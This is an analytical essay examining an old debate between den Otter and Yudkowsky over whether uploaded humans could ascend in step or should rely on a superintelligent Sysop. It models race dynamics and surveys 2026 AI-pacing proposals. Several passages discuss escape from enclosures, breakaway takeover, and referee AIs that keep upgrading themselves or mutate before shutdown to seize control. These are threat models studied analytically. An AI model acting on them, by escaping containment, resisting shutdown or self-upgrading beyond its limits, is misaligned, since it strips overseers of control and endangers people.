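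A person can coherently want to go on having experiences without caring much what kind of person they become. But this limits what the team can offer. Someone who joins to protect their children, for example, cannot rely on their own goodwill after ascending any more than on anyone else's, because they might survive in den Otter's sense but no longer care about the children. So his conclusion applies only to people who share his definition of survival.

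### Why anyone would need a team

Den Otter wanted partners because he couldn't do it all by himself. If he could, he wrote, he wouldn't be wasting his time on the list. Yudkowsky pointed out that the transhumanists had no money or power, and den Otter agreed, calling this a major flaw that deserved more attention than any other. Yudkowsky also thought that having all the Extropians work together would slow things down.

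Yudkowsky made a better objection in March 1999, which was that people whose help you need can choose whom to help. He expected that some huge organisation would be the first to manage uploading, and that it would much rather pick Lee Daniel Crocker, a list member he considered altruistic, than den Otter, who seemed to care nothing for anybody in his way. If den Otter somehow became rich enough to do it alone, Yudkowsky thought, someone would get scared and bomb his laboratories. He concluded that altruism was the best strategy even for a selfish person.

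Den Otter offered recruits an equal chance. But when Yudkowsky suggested that they might fear being tricked, den Otter gave a reply that would not have reassured many of them: "If you let the others cheat you, you'll only have yourself to blame."

The members' need for one another could also hold the team together for years and then fail when it matters most. A member who leaves during the research has no machine to use, but once the machine works, a member who cheats may no longer need the others. At that point, only the team's security arrangements would keep any one member from getting ahead.

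A larger team has more money and talent, but if only one member can win, each has a smaller chance. When den Otter said that the group would probably be much smaller than a thousand, Yudkowsky answered that a smaller group was less likely to get the necessary nanotechnology.

### A thousand peers or one superior

A level start gives members equal chances, but those chances may be small. If only one of a thousand identical members survives, each has a 0.1% chance. Den Otter accepted the arithmetic but thought 0.1% control over a situation was still better than none. A week later he added, "I'd rather fight a thousand peers than one massively superior Power anytime." Yudkowsky replied, "If you have to fight, you lose. Period."

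Den Otter assumes there will be a fight, whether against equals or against a vastly stronger Power. If so, his preference for facing equals makes sense, because a tiny chance of winning is better than none. But the superior Power might be friendly. If the chance of that were only 10%, the people in its care would still be a hundred times as likely to survive as each member of a thousand-person team that fought until one was left. Yudkowsky accused him of confusing control, which is a means of surviving, with survival itself.

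To do better than 0.1%, then, the members have to avoid fighting. Den Otter relied on mutual deterrence for this. He admitted that deterrence was perhaps not very stable, but thought the same was true of an evolving Sysop. He later argued that if deterrence could work for "tribes of highly irrational monkeys", it should certainly work for highly rational Powers.

Yudkowsky had already argued in August 1999 that the nuclear precedent was misleading. Only two countries had enough nuclear weapons to damage the whole planet, he wrote, and any other country that tried to match them would take so long that everyone could see it coming. The two arsenals had grown gradually, so at every stage each side could answer an attack with a roughly equal one. Nuclear weapons also don't copy themselves. With advanced nanotechnology, one person in a laboratory might go from nothing to a complete arsenal in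 hours, and nobody could count on being able to retaliate. There would also be too many players, since even a team of a thousand contains 499,500 pairs of members, and any pair might start the war.

Den Otter's appeal to rationality does not solve this problem. Rational Powers would not attack if they expected retaliation. But if a first strike could destroy every rival at once, a rational Power would have more reason to launch it than a confused one, especially if it thought the others were making the same calculation.

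On 15 March 2000 Yudkowsky said flatly that mutual deterrence would not work for Powers, but on 26 March he accepted that it was physically possible. It would be stable if defence were stronger than attack, or if the victims could detect any unstoppable attack in time to launch an equally unstoppable reply. He put the chance of this at 20–40%. He dismissed another route to peace, Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that perfectly rational players will cooperate because each knows that the others reason the same way.

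He still doubted that the team could reach this balance. It would have to prevent any member from getting ahead of the others or acquiring the means for a first strike at any point on the way from ordinary human to Power, and he did not think anyone could manage that. The 20–40% figure therefore applies to a team that has already reached the balance intact.

### What the odds imply

The two men had been arguing over probabilities since July 1999, when Yudkowsky gave den Otter one chance in a billion of being among the first six people to upload, or 1% on extremely optimistic assumptions. On extremely pessimistic assumptions, he put the chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10%, so he considered concentrating on AI ten times better. Den Otter asked whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that killed its users 90% of the time, and Yudkowsky answered that den Otter was offering him one that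 killed them 99% of the time.

Den Otter thought 1% was too low and fairly pointed out that all such estimates depend on which technology AI researchers choose to work on. If some of the leading ones switched to enhancing humans, the odds would change. On this view, Yudkowsky was demanding better odds while helping to keep them low. Yudkowsky doubted that uploading could be finished before AI, however many researchers switched.

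In March 2000, after Yudkowsky admitted inventing his 30% estimate for the Sysop, den Otter observed that the true value could be anything, including less than 0.1%. Yudkowsky retreated to a range of 10–70%. He considered anything higher overconfident, partly because nobody has seen any sign of alien superintelligences, which suggests that something may go wrong with them. He also argued that nobody knew enough to go below 10%, which would require being almost certain either that advanced minds acquire hostile goals of their own or that nobody can give them stable ones. Den Otter called the range "reasonable enough", though somewhat optimistic, and claimed the same 10–70% for uploads, since he expected superintelligences to be clever enough to compromise. Yudkowsky gave uploads between 0.0000001% and 0.1%.

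The argument for a minimum of 10% is weak. A plan can have a low chance of success without anyone being certain that a particular step will fail. If a plan needs four independent steps, each with even odds, it succeeds only about 6% of the time. Yudkowsky criticised uploading for having too many preconditions, but he did not apply the same reasoning to his own project.

Neither man put the numbers for uploading together. The following formula is a reconstruction and does not appear in their posts. Let q be the chance that the team arrives in step, s the chance that deterrence among its members is then stable, and n the number of members. If deterrence holds, everyone lives. If it fails, one member survives, and each is equally likely to be that one. A member's chance of survival is then

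P = q[s + (1 − s)/n].

With no deterrence and perfect synchronisation (s = 0 and q = 1), a team of a thousand has Yudkowsky's 0.1% chance. With s at 0.3, in the middle of his range, the part in brackets is 0.3007. To match a 10% chance by the AI route, q must then be at least 0.1 ÷ 0.3007, or about one third. The table gives results for other values, still with a thousand members.

| Chance that deterrence is stable (s) | Survival if the team arrives in step | q needed to match 10% by AI | q needed to match 30% by AI |
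|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | out of reach | out of reach |
| 0.2 | 20.1% | 50% | out of reach |
| 0.3 | 30.1% | 33% | 99.8% |
| 0.4 | 40.1% | 25% | 75% |

Almost all of a member's chance of survival comes from deterrence. When s is 0.3, cutting the team from a thousand people to ten raises survival after a level arrival only from 30% to 37%. If deterrence has no chance of working, the same cut raises survival from 0.1% to 10%, so the famous 0.1% depends heavily on assuming a team of a thousand. Using Yudkowsky's own estimate of deterrence, den Otter's plan can compete with the lower end of the AI range but never with a 50% or 70% chance, however well the team stays synchronized.

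The comparison is still unfair to den Otter because it counts the risk that uploading never gets finished, while the 10–70% for AI seems to cover only whether a finished Sysop would be safe. Yudkowsky had complained in August 1999 that his chances of getting AI ready before nanotechnology were "dropping into the 30s". If that means about 35%, the AI route as a whole would have a 3.5% to 25% chance of success, and at the bottom of that range den Otter's team would need a q of only about 12%.

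The formula also counts every failure to arrive in step as death, but if one member got ahead and happened to be kind, the rest would live. Yudkowsky said he saw humans as a special case of AIs. If an upload that got ahead were as likely to be benevolent as an AI, a team that fell out of step would be about as safe as people who relied on an AI from the start. Den Otter's plan would then be worse mainly because it took longer and gave a war more time to break out first. Yudkowsky did argue this, but he also thought uploads were more likely than AIs to go mad.

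These arguments consider survival but not the size of the prize. Yudkowsky estimated that a person under a Sysop would get 10^47 particles to compute with, and the sole surviving upload 10^56. Someone who valued every particle equally should therefore prefer uploading even at his lowest odds, because a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^56 particles gives an expected 10^47, more than a 70% chance of 10^47 does. Yudkowsky avoided this conclusion by denying that a thousand times the mass could provide a thousand times the fun. Den Otter, when asked to choose between a guaranteed six-billionth of the Solar System and a one-in-six-billion chance of owning it all, took the guaranteed share. He objected only that AI offered no such guarantee and that his real competitors were a small elite, not all of humanity.

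### Whether outsiders would gain

Den Otter thought that people who never joined would benefit too. In July 1999 he argued that if uploads kept the key parts of their personalities, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the others would probably not risk a lethal conflict over it. If their personalities changed beyond recognition, he thought humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. He concluded that everyone's chances were probably better than 10%, and that members' chances might be as high as 50%.

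Yudkowsky thought the complete change of personality was much more likely. He added that if two plans would end equally well, the one more likely to succeed is better, and he expected a nuclear or nanotechnological war to come before synchronised uploading. Den Otter himself sounded less protective in March 2000, when he wrote that if erasing the rest of humanity was the most logical course, all ascending minds would take it, whoever they had been.

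The claim about outsiders requires more than the self-interested argument does. For a member to survive, the team must arrive together, deterrence must hold, and the resulting Power must count as the same person. None of this requires kindness, since a thousand complete egoists who deterred one another would all live. Outsiders cannot deter a Power, so they need at least one member who still cares about them after ascending and will credibly threaten war on their behalf. They therefore depend on the goodwill that den Otter told members not to rely on.

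A large team is more likely to include someone who stays kind. If each of a thousand members independently had a 1% chance of remaining altruistic, at least one almost certainly would. But the chances may not be independent, because the same procedure might change everyone in the same way. A large team is also more likely to include someone who turns hostile, and a hostile Power might kill the humans before their protector could react. The protector could then only avenge them, at the risk of its own life, and the attacker might well doubt that it would do so.

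## Whether a group can be kept advancing at the same rate

Den Otter promised the members of his team an equal start, but their survival would depend on staying equal afterwards. One switch could start everyone ascending at the same moment. After that, nobody must pull ahead until all of them are Powers. Yet the members would differ from the outset, if only because one has a better memory and another finds a lucky change to their own mind.

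If b in the growth model were negative, those differences would shrink in relative terms, and the team would hardly need supervision. A positive b would widen them until one member was far ahead of the rest.

The starting moment matters even less on the route den Otter preferred. In July 1999 he explained that by "uploading technology" he meant the whole range of neural interfaces and enhancements, and that he strongly favoured a gradual approach over an instantaneous procedure. A team that ascends gradually has to keep its members matched on every implant and upgrade for years.

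### The first member to rewrite their own mind

On 26 March 2000 Yudkowsky called upgrading "an inherently runaway process, and therefore inherently unsynchronized". He thought motive would matter as well as speed, because the first member to get far enough would see that somebody else might soon write a Sysop and would hurry to write one first. Even if all the members kept their original personalities, he believed the first one able to rewrite their own source code would end up as the only Power.

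Even a member who wished the others well would have the same reason to act, because waiting means leaving everyone's fate to another person whose mind is also changing. But the leader has to know they are ahead, and the lead has to be big enough to use. A member who is one per cent ahead and cannot see what the others are doing may start something the others can still stop.

Yudkowsky thought the plan would fail anyway, because it has to work at every stage of the group's advance. If attack beats defence at any stage, or one member's growth runs away, only one member survives. He expected both to be true at every stage. That was a hunch about machines nobody had built, but his point that a single failure is enough holds whatever the odds are at each stage.

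### Candidates for referee

If the members won't advance at the same rate by themselves, they need a referee, meaning a person or machine that makes them do so. The two men considered several.

One proposed judge was a human who stays unenhanced. In November 1999 Yudkowsky described how he would upgrade himself if he were an upload. He would want three people, two to take turns modifying suspended versions of each other and one "baseline normal" to supervise. He added that any of the three would probably have a chance to seize power, so den Otter's community of selfish uploads would need something more complicated and more error-prone. Within days he offered to serve as the unenhanced judge himself. Ascension can't change such a judge's character, but the judge understands less and less of what they are judging. They might be able to cut the power, but to do it in time they would have to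 recognise a breakaway planned by a mind far cleverer than their own. By the following March Yudkowsky had ruled the idea out, writing that the uploads could not trust their safety to a human judge or to any process composed of humans.

Den Otter preferred to have a "dumb" computer run the upload sequence. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could build one. He argued that an AI intelligent enough to be useful would see that it needed to improve, and that by the time people could write a capable AI that did not improve itself, he could build a self-improving one in a basement. Den Otter replied that Yudkowsky was overestimating the task. A destructive scan might require an intelligent AI, but gradual replacement was "just fancy neurosurgery", which clever humans could manage with powerful, mindless computers.

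Den Otter's answer is reasonable for the start, since a timer can begin a thousand operations at once. But to keep the members advancing at the same rate, the machine would have to judge whether a change that a superhuman mind made to itself put it ahead of the others. A machine with no understanding of minds can only ration things it can count, such as processor time and energy, and a member who found a better way to think would get ahead on the same ration.

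A superior mind could make that judgement. But den Otter's compromise relied on artificial minds that would boost some members, slow others and then shut down, and he admitted that they might mutate before shutting down and kill or take over everyone. Boosting people is also risky. Yudkowsky believed that people could build new habits to replace the old ones if their minds changed gradually, but that several changes at once might cause insanity. A careful referee would therefore have to hold everyone to the pace of the slowest member.

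The referee might also never shut down. Yudkowsky once considered an AI that would upload humanity and then pause for a few thousand subjective millennia before becoming able to discover an objective morality. He gave up the idea because an AI unsure whether pausing was right would reason that upgrading itself a bit further would make it sure. A referee could similarly reason that one more round of supervision would make the members safer. If it did leave on schedule, growth would resume without it, so it could leave safely only if the members had reached some ceiling on their abilities or could already deter one another.

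Den Otter had two ideas for managing without a referee. One was for the participants to upload into separate, self-sufficient capsules and go off into space. This would stop them from tampering with one another's hardware, but each could upgrade unobserved, and news of a breakaway would arrive late. Light takes about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune, and a Power might get decisively ahead in minutes.

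The group could also merge into one mind. Den Otter knew this would not appeal to individualists, but thought people would be much more connected in fifteen to thirty years anyway. In a sense, merging solves the problem completely, because no separate members remain who could advance at different rates. But each member would have to believe that they would survive in the merged mind, and den Otter wanted to experience the ascent personally. Outsiders would face a lone Power, which is the situation that made him want a team. The members would also have to start merging at the same time, since one who upgraded first could dominate the merger.

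### Who restrains the referee

A referee that can hold back every member must be able to stop the strongest one. It therefore has the decisive advantage that den Otter wanted nobody to have, and his question about who monitors the Sysop also applies to his own referee. Adding a second referee doesn't help, because it would have to be able to stop the first and would then have the decisive advantage itself.

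Den Otter tried to avoid this by suggesting several Sysops that vote, like the computers on an airliner, with no top level above them. Yudkowsky thought people trust committees because human members have different blind spots, which a designer of minds need not reproduce. He recommended putting the redundancy inside one mind, and said several individuals with the same architecture were "just asking for trouble". He was right about identical copies, since they would all share the same flaws. Referees of different designs could catch one another's mistakes, but they would probably improve at different rates, so somebody would have to keep them advancing at the same rate.

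Yudkowsky's defence of the Sysop suggests a better solution. He thought that even a small Power should be able to design a software enclosure that a big Power could not escape, because security is a finite problem. If so, the referee doesn't have to be cleverer than the members. It only has to control the enclosure they live in, and they could all inspect its code before anybody ascends, while they are still equals. An enclosure with no aims of its own is also much less alarming than a superior mind.

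Nobody knows whether such an enclosure is possible, and the superhuman members confined in it would have plenty of time to look for a flaw. Den Otter's worry that a clever programmer could hide almost anything in the code applies here too. Yudkowsky replied more generally that people who can safely build a Sysop that answers fully to them can also build one that protects humanity. The regress can stop at something the members trust before they start, but a team that can build such a thing has less need to ascend together.

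### Someone has to be first

Lorrey pointed out in March 1999 that testing alone would require some people to go first. Those who could afford the procedure would go next, and their effect on the economy would eventually help others to follow. A team that wants to transcend at the same time must therefore either use an untested procedure on everyone at once or give some people a head start.

Den Otter hoped to avoid the choice by testing on animals and then on ignorant volunteers. In August 1999 he wrote that the procedure should also be reversible, leaving the brain intact while consciousness switched between brain and machine. These are sensible precautions for uploading, but safely uploading a chimpanzee would test only the transfer, and the upgrade from upload to Power is more dangerous. Yudkowsky claimed that nobody could even upload a human accurately without the help of a superhuman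 observer. If he was right, a Power would have to exist before the team could make its first one, so somebody or something would already be ahead of them.

Den Otter proposed that uploads test the upgrade on very slow copies of themselves. The slowness keeps a successful copy from using its new abilities, but it also limits what the experimenters can learn. At a thousandth of normal speed, a copy takes nearly three years to live through one day, so a form of madness that develops over months would take centuries to appear. A copy that runs fast enough to reveal such problems in a useful time may also be able to escape.

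Yudkowsky's arrangement of two people who take turns seems more workable. A suspended mind can do nothing while its partner modifies it, and when it wakes up it is one upgrade ahead until the partner has a turn. So the two are almost never level, but neither gets more than one upgrade ahead. The upgrades would have to be small enough that a one-upgrade lead is never decisive.

### How many members can stay in step

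Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking away (this figure is unrelated to Yudkowsky's 0.1% chance of winning). A team of n people then stays in step with probability 0.999^n. The last two columns show what happens if a referee detects and reverses 90% or 99% of breakaways in time.

| Members | No breakaways reversed | 90% reversed | 99% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
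| 6 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 600 | 55% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 6,000 | 0.25% | 55% | 94% |

Den Otter said he did not care whether the team had six hundred or six thousand members, but without a referee, a larger team is much less likely to stay in step. A team that wants a 90% chance of doing so can have at most 105 people. To get the same chance with six thousand, it would have to reduce each member's probability of breaking away to about one in 57,000.

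On these figures, members of larger teams are also less likely to survive. If deterrence has a 30% chance of holding once everyone has arrived, and a failure to arrive together kills everyone, each member of a six-person team has about a 41% chance of surviving. This falls to 11% in a team of a thousand, barely above the bottom of Yudkowsky's 10–70% range for AI, and to below 0.1% in a team of six thousand. But a team of six is much less likely to be able to build the technology.

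The calculation assumes a single opportunity to break away. If the 0.1% applies to every round of upgrading, six people who go through a hundred rounds have the same 55% chance that nobody breaks away as six hundred who go through one. The calculation also assumes that members break away independently, which could make the estimated risk too high or too low. One security flaw might let everybody out at once, so the number of members would hardly matter, and they might even remain level. Members could also conspire, and a faction of fifty might defeat safeguards that would stop any one person.

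Detecting and reversing a breakaway would evidently help a lot, but the referee has to act before the member who breaks away can resist. With b at 1, a member who started ten per cent ahead goes from 1.8 times the others' capability to eleven times in a tenth of a unit of time, so an inspection that comes slightly late may be useless. Reversal must also still be possible. The referee could return a member to an intact brain or a saved earlier state, but that wouldn't work if the member had already sent a copy of themselves elsewhere.

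### When restraint is in a member's own interest

Using a fixed probability treats breaking away as an accident, but members would choose whether to try it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts this with the stag hunt, which the political scientist Robert Jervis used to analyse arms races. In a stag hunt, a state prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the others. Den Otter's team is in a prisoner's dilemma if a member does better by breaking away alone than by staying in step. It is in a stag hunt if breaking away is so dangerous, because of madness or retaliation, that it is worthwhile only when others are about to do it.

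*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the second diagnosis to a race between states to build superintelligence, because the technology would endanger whoever built it. Such a game has two equilibria (outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone): both sides cooperate, or both defect. The paper adds that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when their survival is at stake. That would apply equally to a contract between people about to become Powers. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a post from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, which found that a moratorium is in a state's own interest under certain conditions. The post treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

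Even in a stag hunt, cooperation is hard to sustain among many players. Suppose a member who stays in step has a 40% chance of surviving if everyone else stays too, and no chance if anyone breaks away. A member who breaks away has a 30% chance if nobody else does and a 10% chance if somebody does. With these invented numbers, staying is the better choice only if the chance that all the others stay is above one half. If each member considers every other member 99.9% reliable, staying is clearly better in a team of six. But in a team of a thousand, the chance that the other 999 all stay is only 37%, so each member has reason to break away. At that level of trust, the largest team in which staying is the better choice has just under 700 members.

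*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two competing firms would hold back without outside enforcement. Each firm chooses its speed of development, from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. λ denotes the risk per unit of time that would make racing exactly as costly as it is in the model.

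If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint restraint is not. If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and racing under all circumstances is not. Between these two values, both are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. In the middle range, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. With the same numbers (a constant risk and a discount rate of 3), their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time when λ is 0.9, but only 0.09 when λ is 0.6. Firms therefore have to notice a rival's progress sooner when racing is less dangerous. Den Otter's team would face a further difficulty. In the model a disaster hits both firms, but a member who broke away from the team might escape the harm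 they caused to the rest.

The earlier *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached a less favourable conclusion about information. It models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so when μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, which is roughly how den Otter felt about other people's Powers.

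Suppose first that no team knows any capabilities, even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, the three formulas give these risks of disaster:

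| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Disaster is usually more likely here when there are more teams, more enmity between them, or more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. And when both skill and enmity matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

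Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which supports den Otter's preference for one project over several. But the members of his project would still compete with one another, and any of them could get ahead by skipping the tests before an upgrade. Whether members should see one another's progress depends on how they can respond to it. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information about their rivals only to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting their speed, so each can respond when a rival pulls ahead, and expecting that response discourages firms from trying.

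In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended partly on their opponent's last move and partly on their position in the race, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A simplified game is weak evidence about Powers, but it suggests that a gap that opens by accident could make the slower members reckless. A referee who could announce that somebody had got ahead but couldn't stop them might make matters worse.

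## AI companies advancing in step

AI companies could ascend together in the looser sense by limiting how far any one of them gets ahead of the others. OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter, saying it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it feared that the last stage of developing them might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

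OpenAI's promise would end the race by helping the leader win it. Den Otter wanted nobody to have a head start, whereas OpenAI was offering to increase another project's head start, which would leave everyone dependent on the winner's goodwill. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the other project had the right values, so two companies that distrusted each other could make the same promise and both keep racing without breaking it. It is unclear what the promise requires when several companies are about equally close to AGI.

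OpenAI's later post *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as a reason to trust the company's incentives. But Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 no longer include a promise to step aside. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. His proposal sounds more like den Otter's view, but a company that intends to share a technology still has it before everyone else.

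### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than people could learn to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of such research. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not yet call for a slowdown. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

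The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, the same month. It is a detailed scenario, offered as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown", and several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly and safely. Of the proposals made in 2026, this comes closest to synchronised ascension, because several developers would reach superintelligence under a common restraint.

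The companies' own talks became public in September. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Three days later, *Fortune* asked OpenAI's Sam Altman why he didn't meet the heads of rival companies to work out a plan. He replied, "I think that will happen" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Oreskovic noted that nobody had explained whether a pact would halt some work completely or only slow it down, or who would monitor the pact.

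On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei thought some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
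3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

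Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks on a standards body. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the plan to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind. He wanted the most powerful systems to be tested before their release by an organisation like the one through which American brokers regulate themselves, funded mostly by the industry. Such a body might delay a dangerous product, but it would not by itself limit how fast companies develop models in private.

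President Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", signed an accord with six AI companies on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary and says its subjects include internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

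In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved from cooperation to legislation. He wanted a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, slow the use of AI to build better AI, and pace frontier AI development generally. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What Anthropic's delay achieves

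Amodei also announced that Anthropic had independently delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable.

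Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in the AI race. He explained that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The AI Futures Project was less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days (about 5–7% of the delay), though he thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect. The main reason for the small effect seems to be that Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff and existing AIs can spend the six weeks finding better methods, so the run starts later but may produce a better model.

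Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait, although it is shorter. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed law would impose a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

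A waiting period can slow progress more than a longer one-off delay because it recurs each time a new model is ready to help build the next. In Ord's terms, it puts a floor under the generation time. If each new model must wait 90 days before it contributes, there can be at most about four such rounds a year, however capable the models become. A 14-day wait would allow about 26, which hardly limits companies yet. The previous model can still do research during the wait, however, and Amodei would apply the rule only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might advance through many small improvements that each fall short of that.

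Amodei judged whether the six-week delay was substantial by what it cost Anthropic, while Lifland judged it by its effect on when the danger would arrive. A company that sells its next model six weeks late can lose a lot of money without making the world much safer. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That could slow Anthropic down more than the pretraining delay, since it takes people away from capabilities research that would otherwise continue.

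### Unreleased models

The 14-day wait concerns the head start, invisible to customers, that a company gets by using a new model before releasing it. Its staff can use the model to write code, run experiments and design the next one while rivals and the public still have the previous generation. If better AI speeds up AI research, a company's progress depends on the best model it has, whether or not anyone else can use it.

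Outsiders can only guess how long this private use lasts. A commenter in the forum thread *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* counted seven months between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release, and two to nine months for a version of Claude. Developers spend some of that time on further training and testing, so these figures are at best rough upper limits on how long useful private work lasts. OpenAI had such a gap in September 2026, when Altman told *Fortune* that its unreleased models were so powerful that the company needed to do more safety work before going further.

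Delaying a release can lengthen this head start. According to Lotz, Anthropic's voluntary measures include pausing model launches. A pause protects the public from misuse, but if the company keeps using the unreleased model for research, its rivals and customers wait longer for the same access. The 14-day rule shortens that wait by only two weeks.

An organisation that tests models just before release would also test them too late to limit companies' private use. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and would let the government block either. Lifland expects contested judgements but supports this power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

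### The incentive to race and the order of the runners

Den Otter's contract and a pacing agreement both reassure members that they need not rush for fear that somebody else is rushing. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, wrote that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Amodei made a similar argument about countries. He compared a limit on self-improving AI to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent, and thought that countries would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

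Companies would also be easier to referee, because the evaluators would be watching other humans, at least for now, rather than minds that are becoming superhuman. In race models, restraint can depend on noticing a rival's progress quickly, so evaluators with company badges and laptops might make an agreement last longer. They could only report a breach, though, and someone else would have to stop it.

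Den Otter's promise of equal chances does not apply to coordinated pacing among AI companies, because the leaders would slow down but keep their lead. Amodei wrote that such pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

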